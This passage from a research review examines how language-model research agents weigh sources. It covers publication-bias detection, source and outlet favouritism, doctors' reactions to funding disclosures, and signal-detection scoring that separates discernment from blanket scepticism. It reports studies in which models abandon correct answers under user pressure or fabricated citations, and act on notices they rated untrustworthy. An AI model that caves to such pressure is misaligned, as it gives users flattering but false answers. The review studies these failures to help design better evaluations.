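Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, applied a larger system to 4,347 papers, most of them reporting randomised trials. The system collects each paper's registry entry and protocol, where they exist, and scores the paper on eight aspects of quality. It flagged problems with selective reporting in 64 per cent of papers, about twice the rate of changed primary outcomes in the human reviews. A broader definition or an unusual set of papers may explain some of that gap, but some of it may be false alarms. Vowels and Cummins checked only whether the system extracts information correctly, and it matched expert labels 91 per cent of the time for protocols and 79 per cent for published results. Nobody has checked its judgements on selective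 reporting against expert labels. Cummins also co-wrote both *RegCheck* and the study by Ying and colleagues, so independent tests would be valuable.

Older models had trouble noticing omissions when they had only the paper. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), models checked trial reports against a standard list of what such reports should contain. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, agreed only modestly with experts (a kappa of 0.28). A common error was marking an item "not applicable" when the researchers had failed to report it, particularly for changes to a trial's outcomes.

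Some agents now run the statistical tests as well. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for papers, extracts and combines their results, draws a funnel plot, and runs Egger's test and trim-and-fill. The researchers compared it with an expert review of whether AI-written messages persuade people better than human-written ones. Egger's test suggested that smaller studies reported larger effects, both in the agent's set of studies (P = .006) and in the experts' (P = .018).

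The combined effects were less similar. The agent's estimate was 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226), while the experts' was 0.020, close to zero. Taherinezhad and colleagues count this as close agreement because the difference is under 0.20. But missing and altered results inflated the effect of the older antidepressants by only 0.10, so an agent could miss a bias of that size entirely and still be in close agreement with the experts by this standard.

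The agent also missed two of the experts' seven studies. Its search didn't find one, and it couldn't download the full text of the other. If papers behind paywalls differ from free ones, leaving them out creates a bias much like publication bias, so the agent should list the papers it couldn't open.

The main benchmark for this kind of work, *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026), would penalize an agent for listing a real but unpublished trial it found in a registry. The benchmark scores agents on 422 published meta-analyses, partly by comparing the studies an agent includes with those the original reviewers included. Any entry that matches no article in the benchmark's collection lowers the agent's precision.

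In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI systems that search for, write and evaluate research may amplify publication bias by a factor of 2.18. That number is the product of three assumed multipliers, 1.4 for searching, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for evaluating. Chauhan presents them as rough estimates based on related research, and nobody has measured them in a working system.

### What an end-to-end test would need

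No study seems to have measured whether an agent can do the whole job, from noticing that results may be missing to reaching a conclusion close to the full record. The antidepressant trials would be a good place to start, because the FDA's files supply the answer. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* shows how to separate the two sources of error, using three sets of data:

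1. the published trials, with the results as the journals reported them
2. the same trials, with the results from the FDA
3. all the trials, with the results from the FDA.

The difference between the first and second sets measures the effect of selective reporting, and the difference between the second and third measures the effect of unpublished trials. Researchers could give an agent the journal articles, let it search registries and regulators' records, and see how far its estimate moves from the first set's result towards the third's.

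The test would also need literatures with little bias, to catch agents that overcorrect. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* uses antipsychotic trials as an example of weak bias. The vortioxetine trials would also work, because the journal reports match the FDA's. The score should average the absolute errors, so that an agent whose estimates are 0.10 too high on some drugs and 0.10 too low on others doesn't appear accurate. The test should also record how many missing trials and switched outcomes the agent found, and how often the agent's stated range contained the FDA's figure.

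Current models have probably read about the antidepressant study, so a good score might reflect memory. To prevent this, researchers could invent trials of fictional drugs, choose the true effects and publication rates, and write the papers and registry entries to match. They could then vary one thing at a time, such as the share of null trials published or whether the small trials enrolled sicker patients.

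*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a broader comparison across medical fields. Researchers would measure the gap between each field's success rates in journals and in registries, then check whether language models make larger errors where the gap is larger. Fields differ in many other ways, so a correlation would not prove that missing results cause the errors, but it would show where an agent most needs to search beyond the journals.

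## When the source is judged instead of the evidence

Knowing a source's reputation and interests can also mislead an agent. If it believes a claim because a respected institution made it, or rejects one because a company did, it is judging the source instead of the evidence. Researchers have found plenty of evidence that language models favour certain sources, but most of the evidence on excessive suspicion comes from studies of people.

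### Preferring a familiar name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models, most of them small, on pairs of news stories, research papers or product listings. The two items in a pair had the same meaning but named different sources, and the model had to choose the better one. A model that judged only the text would choose each source about half the time. The larger models often had clear favourites, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on which sources to favour.

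Some of these preferences are sensible. When recommending papers for a seminar, models chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19 per cent if they were about computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when it was listed by its full name, but in only 53 per cent when it was listed by its handle on X. Models also often reacted differently to an outlet's founding year than to its age, although both give the same information.

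Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article of each kind and chose one. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the choices tended to follow the names. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those names appeared above right-leaning articles. Counting only which articles a model picked could easily make a preference for certain outlets look like a preference for certain opinions.

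Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes made it stronger. A more specific instruction worked better in a separate shopping test. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent. In the airline tests described earlier, a clear criterion also protected users better than a request for independent advice.

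### When two sources contradict each other

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting facts. They wrote 7,440 pairs of contradictory statements about invented people, places and organisations, such as two dates of birth for one person. They attributed each version to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Because the facts and sources were all invented, the models could not rely on memory or on the reputation of a real outlet.

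Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This ranking is defensible when the source is the only information available, because a civil registry is more likely than a stranger's post to have someone's date of birth right.

But repetition easily overturned this preference. When one social media user's statement appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, and the probabilities shifted by about 30 points on average. When the statement appeared once with two users named as its sources, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government's. The models responded more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Ten copies of one press release could sway an agent with this weakness, even if it rated press releases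 as poor sources.

Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repetition. This training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original source preferences. All these tests used fairly old models that had to give an immediate multiple-choice answer, so an agent that reasons before it answers may do better.

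### Choosing the worse item from a favoured site

An agent that runs its own searches also has to choose between items that really differ. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) tested 12 agent models on 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or scholarly papers. Each agent searched the web, received up to ten results and selected those that suited the request. A separate model, which could not see the source names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met.

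To measure favouritism, Song and colleagues compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. They rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position, since agents may favour whatever comes first. All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. Ten preferred Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so better models will not necessarily fix the problem.

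The researchers then looked at pairs where one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. The table gives the median rate at which agents chose the worse result.

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Agent chose the worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

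The 68 per cent figure does not prove that the names caused these choices. Song and colleagues labelled a site "preferred" because agents tended to select its results, and those results may have had other advantages, such as fuller descriptions, that the list of requirements did not cover. To test the effect of names separately, they swapped the sources shown on pairs of results and left the text unchanged. Agents chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often under a preferred name, depending on the model. For scholarly papers, which matter most to a research agent, the difference was 9 to 21 points. The name therefore affects the choice, but probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 68 and 2 per cent.

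### Two possible causes and what reduces them

Song and colleagues propose that a model may learn in training to use the source as a shortcut for judging quality. To test this, they trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from invented shops, rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the request, not for choosing a shop by name. When one shop had the better product in 80 per cent of pairs, the models later chose that shop's product 70 to 75 per cent of the time, even when both products met the request equally well. When the shop had the better product in only 20 per cent of pairs, they chose its product 25 to 29 per cent of the time. A research agent could pick up the same habit if the best answers in its training usually cited the same few journals.

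Training on balanced examples removed most of the models' existing preference for Amazon. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54 to 63 per cent of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50 to 52 per cent of the time.

The other proposed cause is missing information. When a user asked for a cheap product and the listing gave no price, some agents reasoned that a favoured shop usually has low prices. Song and colleagues tried three remedies on five models, which had chosen the preferred shop's product 69 to 96 per cent of the time:

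- Adding the same suitable price to both listings lowered that rate by 3 to 28 points.
- Telling the models that the source had no relation to the price changed it by about one point at most.
- Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap lowered it by 7 to 23 points.

The last of these replaces one assumption with another that may be just as unfounded, so it is a poor model for research. Supplying the missing fact is safer. If an abstract doesn't say how many patients took part, the agent should look up the number instead of assuming that a famous journal wouldn't publish a small trial.

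### Judging a paper by its author

Models also rate a text differently when they are told who wrote it. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) had four older models rate abstracts on ten criteria, such as grammar and the clarity of the research question. It then added either an invented CV for the first author, strong or weak, or the name of a famous researcher. These additions changed the scores, though they had no bearing on the quality of the abstracts. Weak CVs had the most consistent effect, so the models seem to have penalised obscurity more reliably than they rewarded prestige.

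The size of the effect is uncertain. Many abstracts already had top marks, so the researchers looked for rises among the lowest-scoring abstracts and falls among the highest-scoring. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average when anything in a prompt changes, which may explain some of the shifts. A neutral CV would have been a useful comparison.

Newer models can be influenced by whether an argument fits its stated author. In an experiment reported in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), models rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when the identical text was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. It gave a civil-rights argument nearly the same score under both names (0.72 and 0.74). The low national-security score more likely reflects a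 mismatch between a hawkish argument and an anti-war group than a general dislike of CODEPINK, which would have lowered the civil-rights score too. The model's written assessment also included doubts about whether the group had made the hawkish argument.

The doubt was reasonable, since Loi had invented the attribution, but it has no bearing on the argument's quality. Loi recommends answering three questions separately: how strong the argument is, how credible the source is on this subject, and whether the source really made the argument. If the source did make it, the fact that it is out of character may even count in the argument's favour, as it does with an admission against interest. In an earlier, informal test, Claude Sonnet 4 applied this logic in some conversations and the opposite logic in others, without explaining when each was right.

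Expectations about a source can also be stereotypes. Loi cites a test in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent to zero when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". An agent should base its expectations of a source on the source's record and published positions, not on its nationality.

### Doctors and company-funded trials

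Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on distrust of interested sources, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the researchers asked 269 internal medicine specialists to read abstracts about three imaginary drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. They randomly varied the quality of each trial's methods and its funding statement. Each abstract named either no funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

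The doctors recognised good methods. According to MDedge, a medical news site, they were 36 per cent less likely to prescribe a drug after a weak trial than after a middling one. But they were also 32 per cent less likely to prescribe it when a company had paid for the trial than when the abstract named no funder, and half as inclined to prescribe it as when the NIH had paid. Company funding therefore reduced their willingness to prescribe almost as much as a drop from middling to weak methods did. It also reduced their confidence in rigorous and weak trials by similar amounts.

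This worried Kesselheim and colleagues. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that a trial's rigour "should be a primary determinant of its credibility". The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published the study with an editorial called "Believe the data". *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, took the doctors' side.

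It is reasonable to discount even a rigorous published trial somewhat, because readers can't tell from its rigour whether the sponsor left other trials unpublished.

To see how large that discount should be, suppose that 100 drugs work and 100 do not, and that independent trials report a benefit for 80 of the working drugs and 10 of the useless ones. A doctor who reads one of these 90 favourable reports should be 89 per cent confident that the drug works. The Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found favourable results 1.27 times as often in sponsored studies, which here would mean 114 favourable reports instead of 90. Even if all 24 extra reports were about useless drugs, the doctor should still be 70 per cent confident. Sponsorship is therefore a reason to trust the trial less, but not to ignore it. The discount should be smaller if the company registered the trial in advance and no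 other trials of the drug are missing, although the doctors in the experiment had no way to check that.

Two later experiments did not find the same distrust. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. Those who saw a company's name rated the abstract's credibility 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial's result mattered more. The psychiatrists rated the abstract 5.10 when the new drug was no better than an existing one and 4.29 when it was better, although the methods had the same weaknesses in both cases. The lower rating for the positive result may be a sensible response to publication bias.

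The same psychiatrists strongly agreed that a company can influence a study's results (an average of 8.0 out of 10), but they did not apply this belief to the abstract they were reading. Similarly, language models could identify spin but were still swayed by it.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read abstracts with no disclosure, the funder's name, or the funder's name and the authors' financial ties. The abstracts came from 75 real company-funded trials with favourable conclusions. The doctors' confidence in those conclusions was 0.4 points lower out of 10 with full disclosure than with none. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.4, and the researchers had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, so a moderate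 one remains possible.

These differences may come from how the disclosures appeared. Each of Kesselheim's doctors read three abstracts, often with different funders, which encourages comparison. The French doctors read only one, with the disclosure at the end. An agent's designer therefore can't assume that naming a funder will always affect readers, or the agent itself, in the same way.

### Warnings that lower belief in everything

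A designer might try to make an agent more careful by warning it about misleading sources. Similar warnings can make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. In the US and Poland, most of the interventions lowered belief in both kinds of claim. The results in Hong Kong pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had gone.

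Hoes and colleagues also designed alternatives that they hoped would avoid this problem. One gave tips for spotting bias instead of fake news, to make people think about the motives behind a story without distrusting all stories. That goal is close to what a designer would want from a research agent, but the bias tips did not clearly do better than the usual ones.

Making people more suspicious of everything they read can do more harm than good if most of it is true. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, 95 of them true, and would normally believe them all. If a warning makes this reader reject 10 per cent of the false stories and 3 per cent of the true ones, the reader will reject, on average, half a false story and nearly three true ones.

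Training can have the same weakness. In the online game Bad News, players learn six common misinformation techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories, by spreading misinformation. Early studies reported that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. Players may have become better at telling true headlines from false ones, or they may only have become more sceptical of all headlines. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis that separated these two explanations. In all but two of the earlier experiments, players became more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

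One of the two exceptions, a study of 1,002 people in India, used different headlines before and after the game, and the later ones may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in the opposite order. This time the players neither improved nor became more sceptical.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a meta-analysis in which training of this kind improved people's overall ability to tell true from false. It also suggests that the rise in scepticism may be partly an artefact of test design. This objection is fair, because the Indian studies showed participants six false headlines for every two true ones, and people who notice this have good reason to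 become more suspicious during the test.

Practice with feedback may work better than a warning. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment by Leder and colleagues in which people who played the game and then did exercises with feedback became very slightly better at telling true from false (by 0.06 standard deviations). People who only played the game did not improve, and their scepticism rose about twice as much.

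Training may also fail to carry over to ordinary reading. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that people with such training are better at recognising manipulation when a researcher asks them to look for it. As their title indicates, the training helped much less in a social media feed, where nobody asks people to look for manipulation.

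Language models may not respond to warnings as people do, but a prompt such as "be sceptical of interested sources" gives an agent a reason to believe less without giving it a new way to tell which claims are true. A designer should therefore check that the agent still accepts accurate claims when given such a prompt.

### Whether motives have anything to do with truth

One way to avoid cynicism would be to ignore motives altogether. Judging a claim true or false because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A sunscreen maker gains if people believe that sunscreen prevents burns, but sunscreen does prevent burns. Similarly, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1993, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman called the policing of conflicts of interest a "new McCarthyism in science" and argued that readers should judge research on its merits,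 not by its authors' connections.

This is right about anything the reader can verify, such as a proof. Loi contrasts verification with testimony, which the reader cannot inspect. If a company says its customers are satisfied but keeps the survey private, the reader has only its word. The company's motive makes the statement weaker evidence, though it does not make the claim false.

An agent reading a trial report can check whether a confidence interval includes 1, whether the conclusion matches the primary outcome, and whether the registry entry agrees with the paper. It usually can't check whether staff recorded every side effect or whether the company left another trial unpublished. Judging the paper on its merits is good advice, but the agent can follow it only for the facts it can check.

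A source's motive matters less as more of the evidence becomes checkable. In the earlier example of the software company and the independent tester, suppose the agent can run a check that passes every true claim but only 5 per cent of false ones.

| Who makes the claim | Confidence before the check | Confidence after the claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 54% | 96% |
| The independent tester | 89% | 99% |

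The check reduces the gap between the two sources from 35 points to about 3. After the check, it matters little who made the claim, and an agent that still rejected the company's version would be committing the genetic fallacy.

The calculation assumes that the check catches both sources' errors equally well. A company that knows which test its customers will run can tune its product to that test, so an unannounced check by someone else is better. Shared data are less useful if the company chose which data to share. For the same reason, a replication by an independent team removes more doubt than a second study by the original team.

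### Critics, rivals and litigants

People who challenge an interested source often have interests of their own. A rival company gains customers if a product looks unsafe. An expert witness for injured workers may receive a fee, as the manufacturer's expert does. A campaign group needs donations, and a scientist who has spent ten years arguing that a chemical is harmful has a reputation to protect. NEJM also has an interest in the dispute over Kesselheim's study, because it publishes many company-funded trials and gains if doctors believe them.

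An agent that suspects only companies will tend to side with whoever criticises them. It could read a manufacturer's study and a plaintiff's study of the same chemical, discount the manufacturer's, and report the plaintiff's as independent research. It would do better to apply the same checks to both. If the two sides agree on something, such as how much of the chemical was in the water, the agent can usually rely on it, because at least one of them would probably have gained by disputing it.

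Excluding everyone with an interest isn't an option either, because an agent answering the cocoa question would then have no sources left.

### Working rules

An agent can avoid most of these mistakes by using a source's interest to decide what to check, and the result of the check to decide how much to believe. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used checklist for trial reports, treats funding this way. Knowing what a funder did helps readers judge whether the trial used a relevant comparison treatment, enrolled suitable patients and reported all its results.

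| Source | What to check first | What would restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company reporting its own trial | The comparison drug, the choice of patients, and missing trials | Registration before the trial began, and results from every registered trial |
| University press release | Causal claims or advice that go beyond the paper | The same claim, equally strong, in the paper's results |
| Software maker's benchmark table | Which rivals and tests are missing | An outsider who runs the same tests and gets the same scores |
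| Expert paid by one side in a lawsuit | Which studies the expert left out | A search method that another reviewer can repeat |
| Campaign group reporting a hazard | The dose, and the absolute size of the risk | The original measurements, or another laboratory's |

The last column guards against cynicism. Whenever an agent discounts a claim because of its source, it should name the evidence that would remove the discount. If it can't think of any, it has decided to disbelieve the source whatever the facts are. NEJM Clinician's comment on the Kesselheim study applies the same idea to drug companies, suggesting that they could earn more trust by sharing their data and methods more systematically.

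The agent's answer is also more useful when it names the check. For example, the agent could write, "The manufacturer ran the only trial. It registered the trial in advance, and a registry search found no others." The reader then knows what the agent did and how much doubt remains. A general warning such as "This study was industry-funded and should be treated with caution" gives the reader nothing to act on.

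The agent should also hold sources it agrees with to the same standard. It can check this by imagining the same document from a funder with the opposite interest and asking whether its verdict would change. If it would reject a small, unregistered study from a sugar company, it should not accept an equally small, unregistered one from a health charity.

The study by Hoes and colleagues is good practice for an agent because anyone arguing against cynicism would like it to be right. The researchers originally declared no competing interests. A month later they published an *Author Correction* (2024) that disclosed one author's commercial affiliation and funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, which they had previously mentioned only in the acknowledgements. An agent that would report such ties in a cocoa study should report them here too. Which result Meta would have preferred is unclear. The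 company might welcome evidence that warnings about misinformation do harm, but Facebook's own tips are a prominent example of the kind that lowered belief in true claims. The researchers registered their hypotheses before the experiment and posted their materials online, so a team without Meta's money could settle the matter by repeating the experiment.

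## Designing a test that separates good judgement from blanket distrust

If a test of vigilance only counts how often an agent resists misleading sources, an agent that rejects everything will get a perfect score. *DRNoise*, for example, always adds a false summary and never a true one on its own, so an agent that ignored all summaries would lose nothing. *GeoContext* (2026), in which models confirm or reject a claimed location, avoids raw accuracy because a model that always answers "no" is right about every false location, even if it can't tell one place from another.

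A fair test needs true claims as well as false ones, and a way to score discernment separately from general suspicion.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that an agent accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that it accepts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, combines the two rates into two measures:

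d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The theory assumes that claims vary in how convincing they seem to the agent, with true claims forming one bell curve and false claims forming another, usually lower down the scale. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If it is 0, the agent accepts true and false claims equally often. Response bias, c, is the position of the agent's threshold for accepting a claim, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the agent accepts claims readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to accept them.

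Suppose an agent accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones. Then z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.77. After a designer adds a warning about misleading sources, the agent accepts only 22 per cent of false claims, but also only 60 per cent of true ones.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
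| After the warning | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| A real improvement | 90% | 22% | 2.05 | −0.25 |

After the warning, the agent is warier but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A designer who counted only the false claims would miss this and conclude that the warning had worked, because resistance to them rose from 40 to 78 per cent.

Wariness can still be useful, depending on how many of the claims the agent reads are true. The warning raises the share of correct decisions from 65 to 69 per cent if half the claims are true, but lowers it from 80 to 64 per cent if four in five are.

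### When d′ and c can mislead

Some researchers subtract F from H. In the example, that difference grows from 30 points to 38, which looks like an improvement. The two methods disagree because d′ assumes bell curves of equal width, and a fixed distance between such curves produces a bigger difference between H and F when the threshold is near the point midway between them. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested a consequence of this assumption in language models and found that changes meant to affect only response bias mainly shifted the criterion, while sensitivity stayed roughly constant. The criterion depended on both the prompt and the model, so a designer should measure c again after changing an agent's instructions.

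Both measures become unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. In one experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), every model was almost perfect on one of the two kinds of item, so differences in d′ reflected only errors on the other kind. A rate of exactly 100 per cent makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half a success and one trial, but the result then depends on the size of the test. An agent that accepts 20 out of 20 true claims gets a z(H) of 1.98, and one that accepts 200 out of 200 gets 2.81. A test should therefore include claims hard enough that agents get some of them wrong.

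The test also needs many claims. With 100 true and 100 false ones, the 95 per cent interval around a d′ of 1.03 runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. Four times as many claims would halve the interval's width.

### Seven models challenged by users

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Correction or Manipulation?* to see whether language models can tell a user who is correcting them from one who is misleading them. They tested seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral on questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. Each model answered every question four times. The researchers kept questions on which a model's four answers agreed, up to 150 that it got right and 150 that it got wrong.

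A simulated user then told the model to change its answer, pushing a wrong answer if the model was right and the right answer if it was wrong. The user's messages had the same form in both cases and gave no argument, so the model had to recheck the question. Accepting a valid correction counted as a hit, and abandoning a right answer counted as a false alarm.

The user applied one of four kinds of pressure: plain disagreement, a claim of expertise, repetition, or a textbook citation without a quotation. The models could not look up the textbooks, which were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

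The table compares plain disagreement (before the arrow) with citation (after it). The disagreement figures include conversations in which the user also mentioned being, say, a student or a manager.

| Model | Gave in to a wrong user | Gave in to a right user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% → 14% | 40% → 70% | 1.63 → 1.58 | 1.08 → 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% → 14% | 46% → 67% | 1.64 → 1.50 | 0.92 → 0.32 |
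| Ministral 3 14B | 53% → 78% | 83% → 86% | 0.89 → 0.32 | −0.51 → −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% → 81% | 84% → 91% | 0.85 → 0.44 | −0.56 → −1.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% → 74% | 90% → 86% | 0.62 → 0.43 | −0.95 → −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% → 97% | 79% → 93% | 0.68 → −0.45 | −0.47 → −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% → 96% | 99% → 98% | too near 100% | too near 100% |

Across all four kinds of pressure, the GPT-6 models had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, while DeepSeek and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama nearly always gave in, whoever was right.

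Measuring only how often a model accepts valid corrections, or only how often it abandons right answers, would be misleading. DeepSeek accepted 79 per cent of valid corrections from a user who simply disagreed, compared with GPT-6 Luna's 46 per cent, but it also abandoned 55 per cent of its right answers, compared with Luna's 4 per cent. Its higher acceptance rate is therefore not enough to show open-mindedness.

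Repetition shows how far the threshold can move while discernment stays the same. When the user kept repeating an answer, GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to wrong users 21 per cent of the time and to right users 83 per cent of the time. Its d′ was 1.72, close to the 1.63 for plain disagreement, but its c fell from 1.08 to −0.07. (Part of this may be because the user repeated the answer up to five times but disagreed at most three times.)

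Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in (both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and the two larger Ministrals). They also made DeepSeek and all three Ministrals worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. DeepSeek gave in slightly more often to citations of invented textbooks than of real ones, though that difference could be due to chance. If anything, the design favoured the models here, because a model that recognised the real textbooks could have used them as a clue.

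Stronger wording made little difference. Only Ministral 14B gave in more often as the user's statements became more forceful, and the GPT-6 models gave in less often.

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to recheck an answer, and to change it only if the recheck or a checkable argument supported the change. This mostly shifted response bias. When the user claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave in to wrong users 1 per cent of the time instead of 7, but also accepted only 32 per cent of valid corrections instead of 61. Its response bias (c) rose from 0.60 to 1.40, with no reliable change in its ability to tell valid corrections from wrong ones (d′). Ministral 3B did not improve. Only Llama discriminated better than it did with both the standard prompt and a simple warning not to agree too easily, and only when the user cited a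 textbook. Some of that gain came from moving Llama away from its near-100 per cent acceptance rates.

In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed a security check. Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, each had 960 conversations without a valid check and never broke the rule. Models that give up right answers easily may still follow a clear rule when they have a reliable record to check.

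A weakness of the d′ figures is that the two rates come from different questions. A model is probably less sure of its answers to the questions it gets wrong, so it might give in more often on those without recognising that the user is right. Keeping only questions with consistent answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### From users to documents

Basta and colleagues tested pressure from users, so applying their method to documents extends it. An agent reading a web page is not being told to change its answer, and it can search for another page if it doubts the first. The method can still be used with research agents, though the d′ values above may not carry over to them.

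*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing documents. The researchers wrote 196 false notices about passwords, payments and schedules, paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation, and asked five models to act on them. When they added a warning about misleading notices, the share of false notices that Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on fell from 29 to 7 per cent, but the share of genuine ones also fell, from 89 to 48 per cent. By the formulas above, its d′ went from 1.78 to 1.43 and its c from −0.34 to 0.76. The fall in d′ could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the warning made the model's actions distinguish better between genuine and false notices.

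After the warning, all five models more reliably rated genuine notices above false ones. But their ratings were a poor guide to their actions. Without a warning, the models acted on 27 to 99 per cent of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. A test that only asks an agent how credible a source is could therefore miss the more important failure, which is acting on information the agent has rated untrustworthy.

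Asking for the rating also reduced how often the models acted on false notices, by 15 percentage points on average, so a tester should let the agent finish its report before asking what it thought of the sources.

Some of the false notices gave schedules or locations that the models could not check. A test of judgement has to give the agent a way to tell true claims from false ones.

### Crossing incentive, quality and truth

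A test for research agents should vary three things independently: whether the source gains from the claim, how good the study is, and whether the claim is true. Kesselheim and colleagues varied the first two in their experiment on doctors. Because the drugs were imaginary, the experiment could measure how much less doctors trusted company-funded studies, but not whether this made their judgements more accurate.

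Suppose researchers invent a nasal spray and write a page claiming that it shortens colds by a day. They make eight versions by changing three details:

- The page names either the spray's manufacturer or a public research council as its publisher and funder.
- The trial has either 1,200 patients and a registry entry from before it began, or 60 patients and no registration.
- Other records in the agent's search collection, including the full results of a later and larger trial, either support the claim or contradict it.

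The rest of the page stays the same, including the adjectives. If the manufacturer's version were also more boastful, nobody could tell whether the agent had reacted to the funder or to the boasting. The paired abstracts used to test spin differ in wording, which suits that purpose but would not isolate the effect of a source's incentive.

Half of the interested sources in this design are honest, and half of the disinterested ones are misleading. Without these cases, an agent could get a perfect score by reading only the funding line. The table shows how four imaginary agents would score.

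| Agent | Interested sources: true / false claims accepted | d′ | c | Disinterested sources: true / false claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes most things | 90% / 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 90% / 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Distrusts companies | 60% / 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 90% / 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Checks only companies | 88% / 15% | 2.21 | −0.07 | 95% / 70% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Checks everyone | 88% / 15% | 2.21 | −0.07 | 90% / 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

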